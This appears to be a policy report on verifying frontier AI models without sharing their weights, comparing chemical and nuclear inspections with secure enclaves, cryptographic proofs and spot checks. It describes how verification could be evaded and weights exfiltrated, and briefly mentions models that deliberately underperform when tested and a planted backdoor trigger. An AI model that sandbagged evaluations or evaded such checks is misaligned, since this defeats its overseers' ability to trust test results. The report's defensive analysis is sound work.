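The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets through managed access, which matters most in a challenge inspection, where one state requests an inspection of another that it suspects. The inspected state must let inspectors establish the relevant facts, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment or logging off computers. If it denies inspectors full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their question another way. The convention's confidentiality rules also require inspectors to consider the state's proposals for protecting sensitive information at any stage of the inspection.

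This protection can limit what inspectors learn. Some companies insist on a "restricted" mode of analysis, in which chemists can't compare a sample with general libraries of chemicals. The OPCW acknowledges that this may prevent them from fully identifying what is in it. An AI test that reported only on an agreed list of abilities could likewise miss a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to list. Managed access also had little record in the most hostile cases when the leaflet appeared, in about 2014, because no state had yet demanded a challenge inspection and inspectors had only rehearsed them.

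### Which protections depend on the sample being physical?

A copy of a model's weights is the entire working model, whereas a physical sample is only a small amount of material. A swipe sample provides evidence about a nuclear programme, but nobody could build a bomb from the dust it collects. The OPCW usually collects 2.5 millilitres of a liquid chemical weapon, which is dangerous but far too little for an arsenal.

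Inspectors can't test a model by taking a small portion of it, as they can with soil. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, uses only about 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion weights for each fragment of text. But the selection changes with the task, as Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) explains, so the rest have to be available too. Dividing a sample among laboratories is therefore much safer than distributing copies of a model. If a laboratory mislaid its eighth of a typical soil sample, about 30 grams of soil would be missing, but a mislaid copy of the weights could give a stranger the whole model.

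Seals are also much less useful for models than for physical samples. A broken seal on a container shows that someone may have opened it, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Inspectors could seal a server cabinet to show whether anyone had removed a drive, but the seal would not reveal a copy sent over the network. Securing a site and monitoring its exits, which the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for in challenge inspections, has the same limitation, because guards who could stop a lorry at the gate could not stop a file sent over the network.

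Anonymous samples would also be harder to arrange. A model may output its name when prompted. Even if the developer trained it not to, its writing style might still identify it. An evaluator from a rival country would probably work out whose model it was testing.

Other safeguards would carry over without much change. Two independent teams could test the same model. An AI body could also plant hidden abilities in models to test its evaluators, and suspend those who repeatedly failed to find them.

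The rule that staff operate the plant also has an equivalent for AI models, which is that the developer runs the tests inspectors request. But this gives the developer more opportunity to cheat than a chemical company has, because an inspector can watch a worker open a valve but can't see which file a server has loaded.

### How long does it take to copy a model?

Mistral (2026) gives the size of Mistral Large 4 as 1.05 trillion parameters, which for this purpose means weights. At one byte each, they take up about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is nothing unusual in a data centre, can move them in 14 minutes:

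8.4 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 840 seconds

Compressed versions store each weight less precisely, so they transfer faster. The sizes below come from Spider's Web, and the times assume the connection runs at full speed.

| Version of Mistral Large 4 | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight | 1.05 terabytes | 14 minutes | 23 hours |
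| Official compressed version | 610 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 14 hours |
| Smallest version from volunteer programmers | 298 gigabytes | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Leading closed developers generally keep the sizes of their models secret, but even a model ten times as large as Mistral Large 4 would take only 2 hours and 20 minutes to send over the faster connection. In the three weeks that the IAEA may need to analyse a single cloth, that connection could carry 2,160 copies of Mistral Large 4, one after another, and every recipient could make more.

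The file's size offers some protection. The full Mistral file is about 35 million times larger than the coronavirus genome, which has about 30,000 letters and fits easily in an email. If a developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, a thief would need nearly ten days to extract the file, which gives the developer time to notice. However, the file fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the limit would not stop an insider who could plug one in. It also would not protect a copy that inspectors had already taken away.

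### Four kinds of shared material compared

Weights differ from physical samples in most respects, but they also differ from genetic sequences, and viruses don't fit neatly on either side.

| | Nuclear or chemical sample | Virus sample | Genetic sequence file | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does sharing deplete it? | Yes, and some tests destroy it | Hardly, because laboratories can grow more | No | No |
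| Does copying leave a trace? | Nobody can copy it; taking some leaves less behind | Growing more leaves no mark on the original | Only if someone logs the transfer | Only if someone logs it, though a large transfer is easier to notice |
| Can it be returned or destroyed with certainty? | Nearly, if the holder accounts for every portion | The vial can, but not everything grown from it | No | No, once a copy is outside the owner's control |
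| Can its identity be proved? | Its composition can; its origin depends on custody records | Largely, by sequencing, but its country of origin may remain unclear | Its content can; its origin often can't | Yes, if the inspector trusts the machine that holds the file |
| Can outsiders study it without receiving it? | Partly, by testing on site | Partly, in the owner's laboratory or from its sequence | Partly, but useful answers may reveal the sequence | Yes, for many purposes |
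| What does someone need to use it? | A laboratory to analyse it; far more material to make a weapon | A suitable laboratory and living cells | A computer to read it; a laboratory to make anything from it | Hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory; a data centre for large-scale use |

Testing a physical sample uses some of it up, which limits how many laboratories can check it. A model's files can be copied without limit, so ten national institutes could test identical copies and compare their results. This would increase confidence in the findings, but the developer would have ten copies to worry about. Viruses are an exception among physical samples, because a laboratory that receives a little of one can grow as much as it needs. The owner of a virus therefore cannot control supply by sending only a small amount.

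Weighing physical material can reveal theft. A laboratory that receives five grams of uranium and returns four has to explain the missing gram. Someone can grow extra virus without leaving anything missing from the vial, but this takes days and a laboratory. Copying a genetic sequence or a model requires neither. To detect copying, the owner has to rely on logs, which the person making the copy may be able to alter.

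Even physical objects can be hard to eliminate. In 2014, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health, decades after all but two of the world's laboratories were supposed to have given up the virus. Destroying every vial might not be enough if the virus's genetic sequence is public, because a laboratory can sometimes use the sequence to rebuild the virus.

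An inspector could delete a copy of a model's weights in front of the developer, but the developer couldn't know whether another copy existed. The developer could be fairly confident that none did only if it had controlled the inspector's machine throughout, kept it off any network, and then destroyed the drives. A promise to delete the model after a test therefore protects the developer much less than a test that gives nobody a chance to take a copy.

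Proving identity is in some ways easier with files. Chemists compare a sample with reference data on more than 5,000 compounds, and impurities sometimes produce false positives, whereas a hash identifies a file exactly. But a vial's contents may not show which factory it came from, so chemical inspectors also record who handled it. They now face a similar problem with digital evidence, and an expert group whose report the OPCW (2020) published considered how to establish custody and authenticity for digital images and videos. Inspectors of a model would similarly need to establish that the file with the right hash is the one being used to answer customers.

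Outsiders can learn a lot about a model without receiving its weights. This is harder with a sequence, because useful answers about it often reveal the part worth copying. An inspector can ask a model thousands of questions, or let it attack a mock network, without seeing any of the weights. Someone with enough answers can use them to help train an imitation, but a short test reveals far less than a copy would. If inspectors need to examine the weights themselves to verify a claim, they can do so at the developer's premises, much as chemical inspectors analyse samples on site where possible.

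Running a stolen model also requires expensive hardware. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral recommends four Nvidia B200 or B300 data-centre chips even for the official compressed version. Hugging Face ran the model on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens per second. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each of its simulated attacks with Mythos Preview, and writing that many at this speed would take 77 days. A real attack would go faster, since the limit also counts text that the model reads, but one such computer could not run thousands of attacks at once. Lautier adds that nobody has published measurements of how much quality the most compressed versions lose.

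Hardware is therefore a real obstacle for a small criminal group, but it wouldn't stop a government with its own data centres. When states consider admitting foreign inspectors, they also worry most about theft by other governments.

### What can inspectors verify once the weights are public?

Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports. Anyone can now inspect the model, and the release cannot be undone.

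Openly released weights almost completely remove the problem of access for an inspector. An institute in Nairobi can examine them for months without asking Mistral or the French government, and one in Tokyo can repeat its tests on an identical file. No government can cut off their access, whereas Washington reportedly cut off Britain's access to closed models. According to The Geek's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами*, Mistral presents it as a benefit that nobody can switch the model off centrally. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) also lists outside oversight among the main advantages of open release.

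However, inspectors can examine only what the developer publishes. Mistral gives selected partners a specialised version of Large 4 that is not public, and any developer could keep a more capable model private. Inspectors also cannot use the weights to confirm Mistral's statement that it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips.

The bigger drawback is that inspectors can do little about what they find. Seger and colleagues point out that a developer can't make users install a corrected version, and that users can remove safeguards and add dangerous abilities. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests, but warns that the protections on its own servers do not automatically come with a downloaded copy. Inspectors who test the published file therefore learn little about the modified versions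 that people may be running. They also could not verify a limit on deployment, because nobody knows how many copies exist.

To have any influence, inspectors would have to finish their work before publication. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral planned something similar, releasing a preview on 6 October and setting aside about three weeks for testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. But Mistral continued training the model during those weeks, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28 per cent in the preview to 41 per cent in the final version. Anyone who tested only the preview tested a weaker model than the one the public received. An agreement on open release would need to give inspectors time with the final file and let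 them confirm that the developer published the same one.

Publishing a dangerous model so that inspectors could check it would defeat the purpose of checking. Seger and colleagues recommend controlled access for researchers and auditors in such cases. The argument for publication is stronger when similar weights are already public, because keeping another set secret then prevents less harm. Lautier reports that Large 4 ranks only fifth among open-weight models on a general index of ability, so its release probably added less risk than the release of a leading closed model would. Mistral concedes, though, that Large 4 could make real cyberattacks easier.

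## How could a model be checked without handing over a copy?

Inspectors can check a model without a copy of it, using methods that range from sending it questions over the internet to asking for a mathematical proof that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer. The comparison below lists the five main methods from easiest to hardest.

| Method | What it can prove | What stays hidden | Whom one must trust | Main cost | Used at frontier size? |
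|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote testing through the developer's servers | How the model behind the server behaved | The weights, but not the tests | The developer, to run the right model and not keep the questions | Staff and computing time | Yes |
| Testing on the developer's premises | The same, plus what inspectors see of the files and machines | The weights, if no file can leave; the tests only partly | The developer's machines, and the visiting inspectors | Vetting, travel and supervision | Yes, mostly by people close to the developer |
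| A jointly guarded facility | That a known file gave certain results on machines both sides had checked | Both the weights and the tests | The guards and the hardware | Building and guarding the site | No |
| A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor | That approved software ran on known files and gave a certain result | Both the weights and the tests | The chip maker, and usually the machine's host | Legal agreements and code review | Only on a small commercial model |
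| A cryptographic proof | That committed weights produced a certain answer | The weights, in some versions | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Heavy computing | No published case for a leading closed model |

### Remote testing

The AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview remotely and published its findings within a week. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the institute as the only non-American tester with access at the time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* mentions daily contact with government testers during the most important phases. Remote testing therefore takes staff time on both sides, but it needs no new technology.

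The main weakness of testing a model on its developer's servers is that the developer receives the test questions in readable form. A developer that keeps them might train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and that model's score would then mean little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to log the questions, but the tester has no way to check whether they do.

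Testers also have secrets to protect. On 1 October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described recent security changes to its frontier testing and the work that remained.

### Visiting the developer, or sharing a building

Inspectors on the developer's premises can look at the model's internal activity, or alter it and see what changes. According to Trask and colleagues, evaluators get direct access to weights for some high-stakes tests, but usually only if they work for the developer or have close ties to it. They know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a copy of frontier weights just to keep the test questions secret.

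Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, which makes visits attractive to a new inspectorate. But the developer owns the machines and could make them display a false hash. Inspectors could bring their own computer to calculate the hash, then leave the computer behind for the developer to destroy.

A jointly guarded facility would deal with the problem of ownership. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a "mutually verified data center", possibly in a neutral location, where states could run computations without revealing their secrets to one another. Both sides would examine the equipment before use and guard it afterwards. The developer would bring encrypted weights and the inspectors encrypted tests, and both would watch the machines being wiped at the end.

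The site could be small if it only tested finished models. Mistral recommends four data-centre chips to run the compressed version of Large 4, so security would probably cost more than computing. Trusting the equipment is a harder problem. According to Baker and colleagues, checking that a finished chip matches its published design is an unsolved problem, and Scher and Thiergart say mutually trusted computing infrastructure would be hard to achieve. Nobody appears to have built a site like this for AI.

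### How does a secure enclave work?

An enclave hides a program's data even from the owner of the machine. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a report, called an attestation, that lists hashes of the software it has loaded. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. The chip also creates a new key each time the enclave starts and uses it to encrypt the memory, so an engineer who removed the memory would find only scrambled data.

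A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. The software's source code must therefore be public, and anyone must be able to build it into a file with the same hash. Each party includes a random number in its request for the report, so that nobody can answer with an old one. Before sending any data, it compares the hashes in the report with the ones it expects.

In a model test, the developer's code for running the model may be as secret as the weights, and the inspectors may want to hide their scoring method. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its code, while the enclave makes sure the hidden parts use only basic operations from an approved list. The list would include multiplying two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection.

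### What have the pilots shown?

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the earliest pilot. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute to run GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of biology questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Most of that time went on steps carried out by people, since moving files and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds.

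*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a public log, in which the enclave publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the model and the tests to the result. Customers who later use the model can get a signed statement with each answer, showing that the answer came from the audited version. The prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

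It worked, but slowly, because the enclave had ordinary processors and no graphics chip. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for the same model on a normal graphics chip. The paper gives the extra cost as 21.7 times, but that figure compares ordinary processors with graphics chips and leaves out the cost of the enclave. The full difference is about 48 times, based on the paper's prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. The compressed model also scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one, so an inspector who tested only a compressed copy might underestimate the original.

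Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the most important pilot so far, Google DeepMind's, on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in Google's cloud on one Nvidia H100 graphics chip with enclave features. AVERI, an AI verification non-profit, tested the model with prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from MLCommons, a benchmarking group, which had never used them on any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

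OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the 2024 pilot used only public material, so neither side risked exposing secrets. In the later pilot, both the weights and the prompts were secret. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. This pilot is evidence that the arrangement works, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe, because the technical report gives no scores.

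The pilot also fell short of its design in ways that matter for an international body. Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary parts that the partners could not fully inspect or restrict to the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders could not rebuild some of the system software to check its hash, and Google's service both signed and verified the attestation. Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. That may be good enough for a partner that mainly fears accidental leaks, but a government that suspected Google of cheating would want someone else in at least two of those roles.

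Model size is another obstacle. The pilot's model ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Mistral Large 4, at 1.05 terabytes, would need at least 14 such chips. Trask and colleagues say that models with trillions of parameters will need clusters of protected chips with encrypted links between them, a setup they have not yet tried.

Speed is no longer much of a problem. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a speed loss of 4 to 8 per cent on H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1 to 3 per cent on the newer B200 with careful settings, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard ones. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the lower figure. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides'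 data, so more evidence should follow.

Trust between states is much harder to engineer. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, and a Chinese developer might reasonably fear that the US government could get one of them to help it read an enclave's memory. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could repeat a test on several makers' enclaves and rely on whichever attestation they trust. This would make the result more credible but increase the risk of a leak, because one faulty enclave would be enough to expose the weights.

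### Could mathematics replace trust in the chip?

A developer can use a cryptographic proof to show that the weights it committed to produced a given answer, so no one has to trust the machine that ran them. In a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector learns that the calculation was correct and nothing else about the weights.

Such proofs used to be impractically slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the well-known zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. Proving time depends heavily on the tools. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a 16-token passage on GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, took almost nine minutes on ordinary processors.

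Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter and token. zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on a 13-billion-parameter model, while Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on one with 32 billion. Some of the gain comes from a better graphics chip, and Sable does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve hides the weights and takes 0.56 picoseconds for each parameter the model actually uses.

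At FlashProve's rate, a model that used 52 billion parameters for each token, as Mistral Large 4 does, would need about 0.03 seconds of proving per token:

0.56 × 10^-12 × 52 × 10^9 ≈ 0.029 seconds

A questionnaire of 500 questions, with 1,000 tokens for each question-and-answer pair, would take about four hours to prove on one graphics chip. At the same rate, one of the UK institute's simulated attacks, with its limit of 100 million tokens, would take 34 days. The real time for the attack would be longer, because FlashProve's rate is for passages of 1,024 tokens and longer ones take more time per token. Nobody has reported a proof for a leading closed model, so these are rough estimates. In late 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) called such proofs impractical at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. The newer figures are much lower, probably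 in part because they spread one proof over many tokens.

Checking only a sample of the calculation takes less computing. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to every intermediate value in under 6 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the network for the inspector to check. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes. It also includes some of the weights, so a developer would want to limit how many proofs an inspector could request.

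Researchers are also trying to prove that training happened as claimed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models of up to 13 billion parameters on a passage of 512 tokens. Proving time rose from 16 to 131 seconds as the models grew about a hundredfold. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, it would take 36 to 41 hours for a model the size of Mistral Large 4. That is practical for an occasional check, but a real training run uses trillions of tokens, so inspectors could check only a few steps.

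Even a perfect proof shows only that the calculation was done correctly. The developer could still have committed to the wrong weights, or the inspectors could have asked useless questions.

### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose a developer in California has finished a model whose weights take up 1.05 terabytes. A body in Geneva wants to know whether the model can break into company networks, and the two agree to use an enclave.

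The developer commits to the model's weights by calculating a hash of them and sending it to the international body in Geneva. Hashing the weights at a gigabyte per second takes under 18 minutes, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. The developer also commits to the code, hidden instructions and filters that surround the model, since any of these can change its behaviour.

The developer could still commit to a weaker model than the one it plans to sell. The two might also differ for an innocent reason, such as compression to make the model cheaper to serve. For that case, Schnabl and colleagues suggest having an enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the old hash to the new one. Inspectors would then know that the second file came from the first, but they would still have to test whether it behaved the same.

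The international body could test the model on secret tasks, drawing 500 at random from a pool of 5,000. It would commit to a hash of the selected tasks before the test, so it could not swap in harder ones later to get the result it wants. If the developer had obtained 50 of the 5,000 tasks, only about five would appear in the test. However, the developer could still guess the general subject, such as network intrusion, and train the model to fail at anything resembling it. The body could also cheat by including questions meant to draw out trade secrets.

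In the protected run, the weights and tests enter the enclave only after both sides have checked the attestation and approved the code. The mock company network has to run inside the enclave too, because a model that could reach outside systems could also send data to them. A flaw in the chip or the approved software might still expose secrets to whoever controls the building. Someone might also learn a little from the timing of the calculations or the power they use, without breaking any encryption.

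Only the signed attestation and the agreed results, a pass or fail for each of ten abilities, leave the enclave. Test code could be written to hide pieces of the model in the results, but ten pass-or-fail answers can carry only 10 of the model's 8.4 trillion bits. Such strict limits also prevent inspectors from investigating a strange result. A sensible compromise would be to keep the full transcripts in encrypted storage that opens only with both sides' keys.

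The site also caps outgoing data at 1 gigabyte a day, in case the enclave fails. At that rate the weights would take 1,050 days to leave, or nearly three years:

1,050 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per day = 1,050 days

A thief who first compressed the model to 298 gigabytes would still need about ten months. The cap would hardly affect the inspectors, because a transcript of 100 million tokens takes up roughly 0.4 gigabytes. But the cap has to cover every connection, and both sides should have examined the device that enforces it.

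A data centre that serves customers could not operate under a cap this low. One that sent out 10 billion tokens a day would transmit about 40 gigabytes daily, so a thief who could disguise weights as replies could smuggle out the whole model in 26 days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* examines the defence of rerunning the model on a sample of conversations to check that it would have given the replies that were sent.

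**Spot checks.** After the release, inspectors choose 20 of the developer's 1,000 servers at random and request an attestation of the model each is running. If a tenth of the servers were running a different model, the inspectors would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 per cent were, the chance would be 18 per cent, though monthly checks would raise it to about 91 per cent over a year. The developer might still switch models between checks, or leave some servers off the list inspectors choose from.

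### What if the servers cannot attest?

Inspectors can instead compare the public service's answers with answers from the committed model. This would be worth doing even for well-meaning companies, because a deviation could come from compression or a software fault as well as a deliberate change. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues of companies that sold access to Llama models, in which a third of the services deviated from the published weights.

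According to *From Models to Services* (2026), Gao's method uses about ten answers per prompt and had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across several kinds of alteration. *One Token Is Enough* describes a method that needs even less text. When asked for a random number, a model will favour some numbers over others, and the pattern differs between models, so many one-token answers can help identify the model.

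For a closed model, inspectors could collect the reference answers from the committed version inside the enclave, without needing their own copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could recognise test questions and send them to the right model while serving other users a different one, so inspectors should use ordinary-looking questions from accounts that the developer cannot link to them.

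The provider can also record fingerprints of the model's internal activity as it answers, and inspectors can compare them with fingerprints from their own run of the same text. But a dishonest provider could write the answer with a different model, then run the text through the committed model to record the fingerprints. These would match even though the committed model had not written the answer.

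### Model tests within a wider system

Geneva would learn about only one declared model from the inspection in California. The IAEA faces a similar limitation when it visits one declared site, and it doesn't judge a country on visits alone. According to Krawec, the agency compares three kinds of information roughly once a year: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other information, including news, trade data and tips from other states. A false statement in one may contradict something in another. If a developer declared one modest model but had bought enough chips to train several large ones, the mismatch would still need explaining even if the declared model passed its tests.

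Krawec studied 24 of the IAEA's tools and assessed in detail how feasible three of them would be for AI. Krawec rated a public database of news, patents and company announcements highly feasible, because nobody's permission is needed to build it. Voluntary reports by developers were rated moderately feasible. Full inventories of data-centre hardware were rated low, because they would need an authority with the power to demand them.

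Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, chosen so that a cheat who got past one might still be caught by another:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept data moving between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work.

They think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but this is partly a hope about future technology. They expect that cheats could get around the chip-based layers and external devices until research progresses. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, although their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

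Scher and Thiergart describe how some of these checks would work. Inspectors could repeat random parts of a declared training run in a trusted data centre. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast internal links but slow external ones, which could send text to customers but would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. This would require access to the building, but not to the developer's code.

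Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. This fairly optimistic estimate is more persuasive because they assumed that developers could spread training across many small sites and that algorithms would improve quickly, both of which would make verification harder. The effort would have to include installing special monitoring hardware and building the shared data centre, and no group of states has committed to either.

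### Would a small public version be enough?

In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose that the law require frontier developers to publish a small "analog" of each large model within one to three months of the large model's deployment. This would avoid many of the arrangements described above. The developer would train the analog on the same data and use the large model's outputs to teach it. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters, or between 5 and 53 billion for a model with 1.05 trillion. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759, a trivial sum for a frontier developer.

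There is evidence that some safety techniques carry over from small models to larger ones. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. They found a pattern of internal activity that suppressed the behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters, then adapted it to models with 1.5 and 3 billion. The trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 5 per cent. Other researchers transferred similar patterns from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

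These results are useful for safety research, and the proposal would let many more people do it. But the largest increase in model size in those transfers was eightfold, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times larger than its analog. The experiments therefore don't establish the claim by Upadhyay and colleagues, who work for the AI company Martian, that findings transfer reliably to frontier systems.

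Analogs would be much less useful for inspection. The plan relies on analogs being less capable than the original, so an analog's failure to carry out a cyberattack would be no evidence that the large model would fail. They would also become available only after the large model was in use. And the public would have to trust the developer's claim that the analog came from the same data and training, unless inspectors checked, which would raise the problem of access again. I would treat analogs as a supplement to testing the real model.

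### What access cannot settle

Neither an enclave nor a proof can reveal a model that its developer keeps secret. The wider checks on chips, data centres and staff might, but they will become less effective if training a dangerous model starts to require fewer chips, because it could be hidden in more places and fewer people would know about it.

Models that behave differently when tested are a problem even if the developer is honest. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and Harack and colleagues list this as an open-ended challenge in testing. An enclave would run such a model correctly, and a proof would confirm that its misleading answers came from the committed weights.

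Besides fine-tuning the model, inspectors can design tests that resemble ordinary work and compare the model's test results with its behaviour in use. Some of these checks need deeper access than a sealed question-and-answer test provides, so an agreement that allowed only pass-or-fail results would rule them out. Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is deliberately underperforming.

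## Should access for verification be tied to a share of the benefits?

An enclave or a jointly guarded site would make it safer for a developer to admit inspectors but wouldn't give the developer a reason to admit them. The influenza framework gave countries a reason to share viruses by tying samples to access to vaccines. A similar exchange for AI would have to reverse the roles.

### Who has what the other side wants?

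The countries that supply virus samples are often poor, and they want medicines in return. With AI, a few companies and their home states hold the models. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to UN scientific panel figures reported in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. Other states want to know that these models are safe, to use them, and to be protected from people who misuse them. Many of these states lack the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems themselves, according to the same panel, as reported in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

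Access and benefit-sharing rewards whoever supplies the resource. Applied literally to inspections, it would have Kenya paying OpenAI for letting inspectors in.

Poorer states also have less bargaining power because they would lose more without a deal. When Indonesia withheld its viruses, rich countries lost early warning of a pandemic. If Kenya walked out of talks on AI inspections, no developer would lose anything it needed, and attackers could still use the models against Kenyan banks. According to UN figures in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, high-income countries have about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six.

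These states do have some claim as suppliers, since developers trained their models on text and images from all over the world. But the developers already have that data, so the states can no longer threaten to withhold it, just as a country can't withhold a genetic sequence that is already in a public database.

### What could poorer states offer or withhold?

Other countries' most obvious source of leverage is that they are customers of American AI firms. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, made this argument at the G7 summit in June 2026, days after the US government had barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. He said he had strongly urged the United States not to keep cutting-edge AI to itself, and warned that American firms could lose value if they suddenly switched off access, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate*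 (2026). He also promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down.

The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* describes as a way for chosen countries or companies to use the models for cyber defence. The scheme would not necessarily let them inspect the models.

In November Macron told a UN summit in Barbados that agreeing to the principles of the Paris declaration on AI safety should be a condition of market access. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the declaration, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

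Countries with large markets have more bargaining power with AI developers. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that India could demand better terms because it is the largest open market for technology giants and OpenAI's second-largest. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants the power to switch off any AI she buys as a condition of purchase, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a developer could decline to sell there. Small states would have more influence if they negotiated together, as countries do when Gavi buys vaccines for them. Even then, a country that shuts out a model loses the use of it.

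A state with cheap land and electricity could make inspections a condition of building a data centre. But the United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power, so other states host little of what inspectors most need to see. A developer could also train its sensitive models at home and use the foreign site only to run them for customers. Inspectors there could check which model was running, but not how the developer had trained it.

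Recognition of test results may be easier to trade, because developers would rather face one test than a separate one in each country. A country with no testing institute could still promise to let an approved model onto its market without further checks. It could also contribute expertise. According to Berliner Zeitung, UN panel member Vukosi Marivate told the Barbados summit that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Testers who speak those languages could find faults that a team in London or San Francisco would miss.

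### What could the holders share?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three motives for spreading AI's benefits internationally. The first is economic growth in poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. The third is geopolitical and includes winning allies, discouraging rivals from racing, and persuading states to adopt safety standards.

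These motives can conflict. An American programme that required recipients to use American cloud services might win customers and influence but leave the recipients more dependent than before.

Dennis and colleagues also distinguish three things holders could share. If the benefit is a reward for following rules, it matters whether the holder can later withdraw it.

| What the holder shares | Examples | Main attraction | Main problem | Can the holder withdraw it? |
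|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Computing power, training for engineers, data, details of training methods | Countries can build systems for local needs | Each resource is of limited use without the others, and some could help build dangerous models | Cloud computing, yes; knowledge, no |
| Use of AI systems | Cheaper subscriptions and APIs, open-weight models | Countries avoid the cost of development | More people could misuse the systems, and about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet | Subscriptions and APIs, yes; published weights, no |
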